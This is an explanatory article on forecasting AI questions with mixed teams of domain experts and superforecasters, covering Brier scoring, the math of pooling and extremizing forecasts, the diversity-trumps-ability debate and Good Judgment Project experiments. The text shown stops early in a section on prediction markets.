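# Mixed teams of domain experts and generalist forecasters on AI questions

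## What a mixed forecasting team is and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means asking people, rather than relying on a statistical model alone, how likely a future event is. Many of these questions are now about artificial intelligence, such as whether a system will pass a certain test by a certain year, how many jobs will disappear, or whether a legislature will regulate. A forecast can come from experts on the subject, from generalists who have forecast well on other subjects, or from a mixed team of both. More loosely, a group of experts from several disciplines is also a mixed team, and this sense matters a good deal for AI. A homogeneous group has only one kind of member.

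### Domain experts and superforecasters

A domain expert is a person chosen for knowledge of the subject being forecast, regardless of their forecasting record. In practice, researchers choose experts by their publications and jobs. For the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) searched an index of economics papers for authors who had written on AI, growth and technological change, sampled research and engineering staff at companies that develop or apply frontier models, and found policy specialists through the staff directories of US think tanks and research institutions. They did not require any of these people to show that they had made a correct prediction before. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 drew its experts from similar places, typically academic departments, research labs and think tanks, according to *The Returns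 to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

Generalist forecasters qualify the other way round, by accuracy across many subjects and not by credentials. The best known of them are the superforecasters, and the label goes back to one particular competition. In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, published a call for proposals, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010). Individual analysts and small groups then prepared most intelligence forecasts, although research elsewhere had found that averaging many independent judgments made forecasts more accurate. The tournament that followed ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities, and each could recruit forecasters and combine their answers as it liked. The intelligence community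 picked the questions, which, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, recount, ran from the price of Brent crude to clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. (Some accounts date the contest 2011–2013, probably because IARPA dropped the other university teams after the second year, as Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* explains.)

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, but they didn't need expertise in any of the subjects (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). In the first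 year, 2,246 people started. At the end of that year, the project put the 60 most accurate, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams of twelve, which then beat every other group in the experiment.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which luck alone would not produce. But the project also gave them a title and able teammates, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". Some of their accuracy may therefore come from the setting, and it is not obvious how much of it they would keep in a group of strangers from another profession.

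The label "superforecaster" now covers people who finished in the top 2% in at least one year of the IARPA tournament and, in smaller numbers, top performers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Karger and colleagues use this definition. Most superforecasters therefore earned the label on geopolitical questions that closed within about a year. It is good evidence that they can forecast such questions, but only indirect evidence that they can forecast AI.

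Generalists may also know a lot about the subject they forecast. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that one superforecaster worked as a plumber and another as a professor of mathematics, and that the better forecasters in the project knew more about politics than the rest. The two categories describe how researchers select people, and one person may belong to both.

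### Why AI questions cross disciplines

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to general-purpose AI, but what happens to those jobs depends on how capabilities develop, how quickly workers and firms adopt the technology, and how institutions respond. Machine learning researchers study capabilities, economists and management scholars study adoption, and policy specialists study institutional responses. Karger and colleagues likewise argue that economic forecasts in general are unavoidably joint forecasts of what AI systems can do and how the technology spreads.

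The parts are only loosely linked. Lee (2026), in *Position*, stresses that capability does not imply adoption. A firm may leave a capable system unused because of its cost, poor fit with existing work, data rules or staff resistance. The larger effects may come from reorganizing whole workflows rather than from automating single tasks. Causation can also run the other way, as when a shortage of workers drives investment in AI.

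Suppose forecasters are asked whether AI will eliminate a million jobs in some country by 2030. In this invented example, there is a 50% chance that AI systems can do the work by then, a 20% chance that firms adopt them widely if they can, and a 60% chance that policy does not prevent the losses if firms adopt them. The probability of the job losses is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 6%. A computer scientist who gets the first number right but takes adoption for granted will say 30%. An economist who gets adoption right but puts the chance of capable systems at 10% will say 1.2%. Both are off by a factor of five because of an error outside their own field.

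Members of a mixed team sometimes appear to disagree when they are forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages: a capability exists, organizations deploy it, and society measurably changes. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor before 2045 could both be right. Averaging their dates would not give a forecast of either event. A mixed team has to agree on what it is forecasting before it can benefit from its members' different expertise.

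### The Brier score

Forecasting groups are usually compared by their Brier scores, a measure that comes from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score as a way to grade rain forecasts without tempting forecasters to game the system. In its common modern form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of exactly 0.25.

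Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they report 70%, they should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Any number other than 70% gives a worse expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

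Brier scores from different studies are not directly comparable if the studies use different versions of the formula. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, it counts both the error on "yes" and the equal error on "no", so scores are twice as large as in the version that counts only the error on "yes", and the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1.

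| Stated chance | Event happens? | One-outcome score | Two-outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | either way | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 70% | no | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 90% | no | 0.81 | 1.62 |

The Good Judgment Project used the two-outcome version of the Brier score. *Brier Score*, a tutorial for a software library that grades forecasts, uses the one-outcome version. Specialists sometimes mix them up. In a 2019 chapter, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues write out the two-outcome formula for a forecast of 60% but give the results as 0.16 and 0.36, which are the one-outcome values. The correct two-outcome values are 0.32 and 0.72. Percentage differences between scores are the same in both versions, but raw differences are twice as large in the two-outcome version.

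A score also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. In Brier's own example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the two-outcome scale. That is much better than the 0.42 a forecaster would have earned by saying 30% every time, but it would be very poor in a desert, where it hardly ever rains. To compare two groups, an analyst therefore has to give them the same questions or correct for difficulty. Mellers and colleagues standardized scores within each question because their volunteers chose which ones to answer. A forecast about 2050 can't be scored yet because the outcome isn't known, which is why much of the evidence on AI shows where groups disagree, and little of it shows who was right.

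### Four ways of mixing

The simplest arrangement is to pool separate forecasts. Experts and generalists each write down a probability without conferring, and a formula combines the numbers. For example, if an expert says 80% and a superforecaster says 40%, the mean is 60%. The formula can also give more weight to people with a better record or more expertise, and IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists both among the factors IARPA wanted teams in the program to try. Independent forecasters make partly unrelated errors, which tend to cancel in the average. However, pooling doesn't let forecasters share information with each other.

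Discussion in one team allows exactly that. An engineer can explain that a benchmark is nearly exhausted, and a generalist can ask how often technologies of this sort have spread as fast as the engineer expects. The dangers are familiar from research on groups, and Mellers and colleagues list a number of them, among them free-riding, groupthink and cascades in which people copy whoever spoke earlier. Teams also tend to neglect information that only one member holds. For a mixed team this last failing is especially awkward, because the information that only some members hold is the reason for mixing in the first place. (The Good Judgment Project tried a compromise too, in which people worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed.)

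A third option is to have different people do different parts of the forecast. Kokotajlo describes a version that Tetlock favors. Specialists with one big theory often forecast badly, but their deep thinking produces detailed causal models and good questions. Generalists can then weigh those models against each other and settle on a probability. In the employment example, computer scientists could estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and economists could estimate what would happen to jobs if the systems had those abilities. The survey by Karger and colleagues has a suitable format because it asks for economic forecasts conditional on slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, although each respondent answered every part.

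Finally, one can look for individuals who have both kinds of skill. The summary in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives this some support. It ranks fifteen factors associated with accuracy, in rough order of importance and confidence, and puts past performance in the same broad domain first and domain expertise sixth. These associations come from geopolitics, so they don't prove that selecting for both would work elsewhere. Finding such people is also difficult in practice, because a record of accuracy on AI requires AI questions that have resolved, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting on artificial general intelligence.

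### What a mixed team has to beat

When two forecasts differ, their pooled forecast always scores better than the average of their separate scores, so beating that average is far too easy a test of whether mixing helped. In the earlier example, the expert says 80% and the superforecaster says 40%. If the event happens, they score 0.04 and 0.36 on the one-outcome scale, an average of 0.20, while their pooled forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the pooled forecast scores 0.36. Squared errors grow faster than the errors themselves, so the squared error at the midpoint is smaller than the average of the squared errors at the two ends. This would hold even if one of the two had picked a number at random.

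In both cases, though, the pool scored worse than whichever forecaster was nearer the truth. A harder and more useful test is whether a mixed team beats the better homogeneous group of the same size. It can when its members err on different questions. Suppose there is a second question on which the expert says 40% and the superforecaster 80%, and both events happen. Each forecaster now averages 0.20, while the pool scores 0.16 on both questions and beats them both. Mixing helps much less where both kinds of forecaster err in the same direction, as they did in underestimating AI progress on a number of questions that have since resolved.

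The condition about size matters because larger groups usually average out more error, whatever their makeup. If ten experts and ten superforecasters together outperform ten superforecasters, the reason may be that the mixed team has twice as many people. The mixed team should be compared with twenty superforecasters, or with twenty experts if experts forecast those questions better, and everyone should have the same time and information.

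One can object that this standard is unfair because it picks the better group with hindsight, while a person who commissions a forecast has to choose in advance. The objection has some merit. A mixed team that reliably scores nearly as well as the better group protects against choosing the worse one, which may be useful on a new subject like AI. But that is a different, weaker claim than saying experts and generalists forecast better together than either group does alone.

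## When adding a different kind of forecaster reduces error

Whether a mixed pool can beat the better of its two groups depends on how accurate each group is and how often they make the same mistakes. A short calculation supports some popular arguments for diversity and rules out others.

### The error of an average

Take one question that several people have forecast. Call the outcome y, one person's forecast p, and the mean of all the forecasts m. Each person's error, p − y, is the sum of the mean's error (m − y) and that person's distance from the mean (p − m). Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(m − y)(p − m). Now average over everybody. The cross term vanishes, because distances above and below a mean cancel, and rearranging the rest gives

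(m − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. In the earlier example of an expert at 80% and a superforecaster at 40%, the average squared error is 0.20 if the event happens and the spread is 0.04, so the pooled score is 0.16. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), but it is better known as the diversity prediction theorem, from social scientist Scott Page's work.

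Making forecasts more diverse doesn't necessarily reduce the error of their mean, because a change of members usually changes the average individual error as well as the diversity. Suppose two people forecast 80% and 60%, and the event happens. Their mean, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. If someone at 20% replaces the person at 60%, diversity rises from 0.01 to 0.09, but the mean falls to 50% and its squared error rises to 0.25. According to *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), Page has argued that more diverse forecasts produce smaller errors. The paper gives an example in which diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

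More spread among forecasts lowers the error of their average if the average individual error stays the same, and *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) extends this to weighted averages. Otherwise, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the identity guarantees only that the error of the average forecast is no larger than the average individual error. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports no evidence of a meaningful correlation between the diversity of estimates and the error of their mean.

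### The condition for two groups

Suppose the experts average their forecasts into one per question, and the generalists do the same. Over many questions, let a be the mean squared error of the better group, b that of the weaker group, and c the mean product of their errors. The value of c is large and positive when both groups miss badly in the same direction on the same questions.

Averaging the two groups' forecasts with equal weight also averages their errors on each question. The mean squared error of the mix is therefore (a + b + 2c) / 4, where a is the mean squared error of the more accurate group, b is that of the other group, and c is the average product of their errors. The mix is more accurate than the better group only if b + 2c is less than 3a. With a = 0.16 and b = 0.20, this requires c to be below 0.14. If c is 0.10, the mix has an error of 0.14, which is lower than the better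 group's 0.16. If c is 0.15, its error is 0.165, which is higher, even though each group is as accurate as before.

The two groups need not have equal weight. Suppose the better group has mean squared error a, the weaker group has mean squared error b, and the average product of their errors is c. If the weaker group gets weight w and the better group 1 − w, the mean squared error of the combined forecast is (1 − w)²a + 2w(1 − w)c + w²b. Compared with using the better group alone, a very small w changes the error by about 2w(c − a), so including the weaker group reduces the error only if c is smaller than a. The best w is then (a − c) / (a + b − 2c).

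| c | Error of an equal mix | Best weight on the weaker group | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 37.5% | 0.138 |
| 0.14 | 0.160 | 25% | 0.155 |
| 0.15 | 0.165 | 17% | 0.158 |
| 0.16 | 0.170 | 0% | 0.160 |

The condition for giving the weaker group some weight is much easier to meet than the condition for giving it half. The first condition fails only when the weaker group, on average, misses by at least as much as the better group and in the same direction. So a mixed pool that is less accurate than superforecasters alone doesn't prove that the experts had nothing to add, since they may have been given too much weight.

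The table also suggests why forecasters often settle for equal weights. Even with a, b and c known exactly, the best weights improve on an equal mix by only 0.002 when c is 0.10 and by 0.007 when c is 0.15. In practice an analyst has to estimate a, b and c from past questions, and may easily lose more through a bad estimate than the best weights would gain. In *Combining forecasts*, a literature review, Clemen (1989) concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well relative to complex ones.

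On yes-or-no questions, even a perfect forecaster can't score zero when the event is partly down to chance. If two groups both forecast 50% for fair coin tosses, a, b and c all equal 0.25, even though neither group has made a mistake. An event with a true probability q adds q(1 − q) to each of a, b and c. This adds 3q(1 − q) to both sides of the condition b + 2c < 3a, so the test still works with ordinary Brier scores. But because chance also raises c, a high c on its own is poor evidence that two groups think alike.

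### Bracketing and shared bias

Suppose a superforecaster and an engineer predict the top score on an AI benchmark at the end of the year. The superforecaster says 50, the engineer says 80, and the actual score is 60. The mean of their forecasts is 65, which is closer to the actual score than either forecast. One forecast was too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. If the engineer had said 40, the mean would have been 45, which is less accurate than the superforecaster's 50.

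On a single question, the midpoint beats the more accurate forecaster only if the other forecast lies on the opposite side of the truth and is less than three times as far away. The superforecaster in the example missed by 10, so averaging in a much less accurate forecast from the engineer, anything from 60 up to almost 90, would still have reduced that error. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) makes the same point about whole panels: less expert judges with independent errors can outperform better judges who make similar errors, because independent opinions are more likely to fall on both sides of the truth.

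Forecasts on a yes-or-no question can bracket (fall on either side of) the probability that the evidence supports, but not the outcome, which is always 0 or 1. Nobody observes that probability, and the benefit of adding a different kind of forecaster shows up only in the average score over many questions.

Averaging more forecasters of the same kind doesn't reduce a bias they share. If superforecasters' probabilities are 20 points too low on average, and individual forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points, one forecaster's expected squared error is 0.04 from bias plus 0.04 from scatter, or 0.08, ignoring chance in the events themselves. Averaging twenty forecasters cuts the error from scatter to 0.002 but leaves the error from bias unchanged, for a total of 0.042. Averaging a thousand would only reduce the total to about 0.040.

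If ten of the twenty superforecasters are replaced with experts who have the same scatter but run 10 points too high, the average bias shrinks to 5 points and the error falls to 0.0045. Adding more superforecasters could not reduce the error that far. If the experts run 10 points too low instead, the mixed team's error is 0.0245, which is better than twenty superforecasters would score but worse than the 0.012 of twenty experts. When both groups err in the same direction, a mixed team is more accurate than the worse group alone but less accurate than the better one.

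### When to push a pooled forecast toward 0 or 1

Averaging also doesn't make full use of what forecasters know when each knows something different. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who sees only the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. A second forecaster sees only the second toss and follows the same rule. If both see heads, both say 50% and so does their average, although two heads are now certain. If only one sees heads, the average is 25%, although two heads are impossible. Each forecaster alone has an expected Brier score of 0.125, and the average gets 0.094. If they told each other what they had seen, they would get a perfect score of zero.

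Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, so that, for example, 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) proves that an average of calibrated forecasts cannot itself be calibrated if the forecasts sometimes differ. The average of well-informed people's forecasts tends to be too close to the middle, and the usual remedy is to extremize it, which means moving the pooled probability toward 0 or 1.

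Suppose an engineer and an economist both start from even odds on an event, and each finds independent evidence that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together, their evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, so extremizing the average from 80% to 94% is correct. If both have read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and the right answer is still 80%. If that report is also too optimistic and events of this kind happen only half the time, extremizing worsens the expected Brier score from 0.34 to about 0.44.

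The forecasts are identical in all these cases, so nobody can tell from the two numbers alone whether to extremize, but it helps to know how people reached them. A team of engineers who follow the same few laboratories probably shares most of its information, and adding an economist makes it more likely that any agreement comes from separate evidence. But a team whose members have all absorbed the same public mood about AI should not extremize, even if their degrees vary widely.

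Disagreement among forecasters gives some indication of how noisy their forecasts are. Forecasters who make no random errors can disagree only up to a statistical limit, so disagreement beyond that limit must be partly noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) describes an aggregation method that uses this limit to correct for some noise, even when each person has made only one forecast. The method cannot completely separate noise from private information.

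### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known argument for choosing team members for diversity rather than ability comes from research on problem solving. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated agents that search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, where each point has a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has an ordered list of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries its steps in turn, moves whenever one leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a team, the next agent starts where the last one stopped.

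With steps of up to 12 points, teams of the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56, compared with 94.53 for teams of ten random agents. With steps of up to 20 points, the gap was wider, at 93.52 against 96.08. The best agents tended to be similar, so when one got stuck, its teammates were less able to find an improvement. Hong and Page called this result "diversity trumps ability" and proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group outperforms a group of the best individuals.

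The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, rejected nearly all of this. She gave a counterexample to the theorem with four possible solutions, two of them tied in value, where the best agent gets stuck and the others can only move it between the tied solutions. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem but, in her view, leaves it trivial, because the assumptions already imply that all the agents together always find the best solution, that the best agent alone sometimes doesn't, and that copies of an agent do no better than one copy. In the proof, the "best" group consists of such copies, so the theorem compares a mixed group with copies of one agent, a choice that no employer or survey organizer faces. In her example with six problem solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, whereas the best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all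 be copies of the top one.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's results but disputed that diversity explained them. If diversity had caused the random teams' success, teams with the maximum possible diversity should have done even better. Instead, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She attributed the original result to the well-known power of randomness in algorithms.

In his reply, which The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study* printed in full, Page conceded that the published proof had left out the assumption about ties, but he considered this a technicality because ties have zero probability when values are random. He defended the strong conditions by saying that the theorem covers cases where the random group always wins, and that the simulations show it often winning elsewhere too. He titled the reply "Ability Can Trump Diversity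 (It also may not)", which is much milder than the original slogan. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not reliable evidence of when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem's relevance to democracy.

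Thompson seems to have the stronger argument about the theorem, but applying it to forecasting raises a more serious problem, which would remain even if the theorem were flawless. The simulated agents can see at once whether a new point is higher, and they never move to a lower one, so a weak member can waste time but can't make the team's answer worse. Forecasters learn the outcome only later, and until then a bad forecast pulls the average toward it. The model therefore offers little support for averaging a diverse group's probabilities. It better fits a forecasting team's search for relevant facts, which teammates can often check once someone finds them.

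### Group size and past accuracy

Page's later paper with P. J. Lamberson, *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, deals specifically with forecasting. It considers types of forecaster whose errors are more alike within a type than between types. It concludes that the most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, while a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors are least alike.

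Averaging n people of one type gives an expected squared error of k + (v − k)/n, where v is one person's mean squared error and k is the mean product of two members' errors. Individual accuracy therefore matters less as n grows, and hardly at all when n is large. For example, suppose one type has v = 0.16 and k = 0.12, and another has v = 0.20 and k = 0.11. Three people of the more accurate type have an expected squared error of 0.133, against 0.140 for the other type. With thirty people of each type, the order reverses, to 0.121 against 0.113. A company that wants five advisers might therefore be right to choose a different mixture from the same pool of candidates than a survey team that can reach five hundred people.

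Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, reach a compatible result from a more general model. They find that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', and that errors that offset each other are even better than independent ones. Their model can show when a less skilled but different member is worth more than another skilled one. They compare such a member to a financial asset that can be worth holding because it does well when the rest of the portfolio does badly. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* adds that in large groups the trade-off between accuracy and diversity is linear.

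However, their definition of a wise crowd is easy to meet. A crowd qualifies if its weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than a member picked at random, where the odds of being picked may favor skilled members. They reanalyzed a sports betting experiment and found that the crowd was wise in this sense even though its members were biased and its predictions were not particularly accurate.

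They also conclude that a weighted average is almost always better than relying on the single best member, unless that person can be identified with certainty. Identifying that person is hard. Mannes and colleagues describe an economist who was the most accurate of roughly 50 in a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005, but ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation for the first half of 2006.

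A compromise between relying on the best forecaster and averaging everyone is to rank people by past accuracy and average the top few, usually three to six. In tests on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 economic forecasts from 1969 to 2009, these small crowds consistently beat the top-ranked individual and did as well as or better than the whole panel. The method only requires avoiding the worst forecasters, not finding the best one, and most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people.

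If superforecasters have the better records, ranking everybody on one list may select five superforecasters and no experts, regardless of how differently the experts err. Picking the top few within each group would keep the team mixed but make its members less accurate on average, and the two-group condition shows whether the mixed team would still have the lower error. Both methods need each forecaster's record on similar questions, which most AI experts don't have.

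### Bias, information and noise

Two pools can have the same Brier score for different reasons. *Bias, Information, Noise* separates three of them. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in a person's forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is the part that doesn't. In the coin game, a forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the real one produces pure noise, because their forecasts vary independently of the outcome.

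Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. They estimated that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by about half, removing all bias would cut it by about a quarter, and perfect information would eliminate the rest. Teamwork reduced bias and noise and increased information, while probability training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. In their later study of aggregation methods, Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex Bayesian methods also used dispersed information and reduced bias.

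A team of engineers can reduce noise just by adding more engineers, so an economist's particular contribution is likely to be different information or a different bias. As the coin game showed, a simple average makes poor use of different information, so the main advantage of averaging the economist's forecast with the engineers' would be any bias in the opposite direction from theirs. If the economist knows something the engineers don't, it is probably better to have them talk, or to use a method that can extract that information.

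That inference is fairly tentative. The model counts overconfidence as noise, so a cautious generalist who tempers an overconfident expert would appear to reduce noise, even if another expert couldn't have done the same. And the data come from geopolitical questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. Most groups of forecasters expected too much change on those questions, while both experts and superforecasters have expected too little on a number of AI questions.

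### What a study has to measure

To show that mixing helps, researchers need forecasts from both groups on the same resolved questions, recorded question by question. Average scores give a and b but not c, and with a = 0.16 and b = 0.20, an equal mix could be clearly better or worse than the better group alone. The average signed error of each group would show whether they share a bias. Researchers also need the error products within each group to work out how twenty experts or twenty superforecasters would have done. Otherwise they can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of group size.

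Researchers should fix the weights and any extremizing before the outcomes are known, since almost any pool looks good with weights chosen afterwards. If the team members talk to each other, the study should record each member's forecast before and after the discussion. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a gain came from the discussion or could have been produced by a formula that combined the separate forecasts.

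Getting enough questions is likely to be the hardest part. Suppose the gap between the mixed pool's score and the better group's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. With 25 independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.02, as large as the gain in the favorable example above. Using 100 independent questions would reduce it to 0.01. But AI questions are rarely independent, because one unexpectedly capable model can settle a dozen of them in the same direction, so 100 AI questions may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

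## Randomized experiments on forecasting teams

The Good Judgment Project met several of these requirements. Its first two years produced 199 resolved questions, and its researchers randomly assigned most participants to work alone or in teams. However, they never assigned anyone by profession or field. The questions were about geopolitics and stayed open for 102 days on average. The experiments are therefore good evidence on whether teams help and whether selecting accurate people helps, but only indirect evidence on mixing experts with generalists.

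### Working alone and working in teams

In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly divided 1,593 people among nine conditions, about 177 to each. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 that shared news and argued on a website. Within each arrangement, people took a course of about 45 minutes in either probability or constructing scenarios, or took no course. The probability course taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

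In the second year, the researchers dropped the scenario course and the condition in which people saw the crowd's forecasts, cut the teams to 15 members at most, and added the elite teams. Team members always entered their own forecasts and did not have to agree. These are the second-year scores on the two-outcome scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
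|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teams were more accurate than people working alone in both years, and in the first year the accuracy of people who could see the crowd's forecasts fell between the two. So seeing other people's numbers helps somewhat, and hearing their reasons seems to help more. However, team members also received extra instruction in demanding good evidence and giving useful criticism, and they could see their team's score on a leaderboard, so the experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of coaching and rivalry.

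Training generally helped less than teamwork, but it required very few resources. AI researchers could take the same course, although the project didn't test it on domain experts.

The teams' lead grew as questions neared their deadlines. Among untrained and probability-trained people in the two years, teams were ahead by 0.02 to 0.08 in the first week and by 0.08 to 0.10 in the last. This is probably because news arrives as a deadline approaches, and fifteen people notice more of it than one person does. A question about AI in 2040 will be far from its deadline for many years, so the smaller first-week gains are probably the better guide for long-range forecasts.

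These scores are for individual members, but people who commission a forecast usually want one number from the whole group. Teamwork may improve the accuracy of that number less. Suppose people working alone have an average squared error of 0.20 and a spread of 0.06, so their mean forecast scores 0.14. If discussion cuts the average error to 0.15 but also cuts the spread to 0.01, the members have improved but their mean forecast still scores 0.14. Kokotajlo quotes figures that fit a milder version of this. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on average, but only about 10% more accurate than "the wisdom of the crowd", which presumably means a pooled forecast.

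Teams also can't do much about a surprise that nobody's reasoning allows for. One question in 2011 was whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate for a period that long, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 15%, while untrained people working alone averaged 1.31, equivalent to about 19%. The teams may well have been right to go lower, since events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen.

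### What made the elite teams accurate

In the middle weeks of a question, members of elite teams scored 0.19, against 0.28 for trained members of ordinary teams. They had been selected for accuracy, but they also worked harder, answering 95 questions on average, against 61 in ordinary teams, and making 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6. They were also more likely to share news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* attributes their success to four causes that reinforce each other: ability and thinking style, skill at the particular task, motivation, and a richer working environment. The list is plausible, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

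Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, compared people who barely qualified for an elite team with people who barely missed, to separate the effect of the team from the effect of selecting better forecasters. First-year scores near the cutoff differed so little that luck largely decided who was invited. An invitation improved second-year accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). This estimate includes people who declined, so the effect of joining was probably larger.

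Horowitz and colleagues go too far in attributing this to teamwork itself. The comparison group included people who worked alone and people in ordinary teams, and some had no training. Invited forecasters received a title, training and excellent colleagues all at once, and any of these could have produced the gain. The result rules out the idea that elite teams were accurate only because accurate people joined them. It also raises the possibility that a domain expert would improve by working with superforecasters, but everyone invited was already close to the top in accuracy.

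By the fourth year, the project had enough superforecasters to divide them between two systems. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared 139 superforecasters in ten teams and 122 who traded individually in a prediction market with ordinary crowds more than three times as large. These scores are for each crowd's combined forecast on 136 questions, again on the two-outcome scale:

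| System | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |

Elite crowds were about 21% more accurate overall, and hundreds of extra people didn't make up for the difference in skill. A plain average of two elite teams, or 24 to 28 people, scored 0.176 (lower is better), against 0.228 for all 430 people in the ordinary teams. The elite crowds' whole advantage was in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. They were no better calibrated than the ordinary crowds. Knowledge of a subject presumably helps with discrimination too, which is some reason to think experts could contribute.

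Averaging all ten elite teams instead of two added more than a hundred superforecasters but improved the score only from 0.176 to 0.166. Atanasov and colleagues compared the elite and ordinary crowds but did not test a pool of both, so their results don't show whether adding some ordinary forecasters would have reduced the error further.

### Teams against prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Markets also combine people with different knowledge, since anyone who thinks they know more than the others can bet more.

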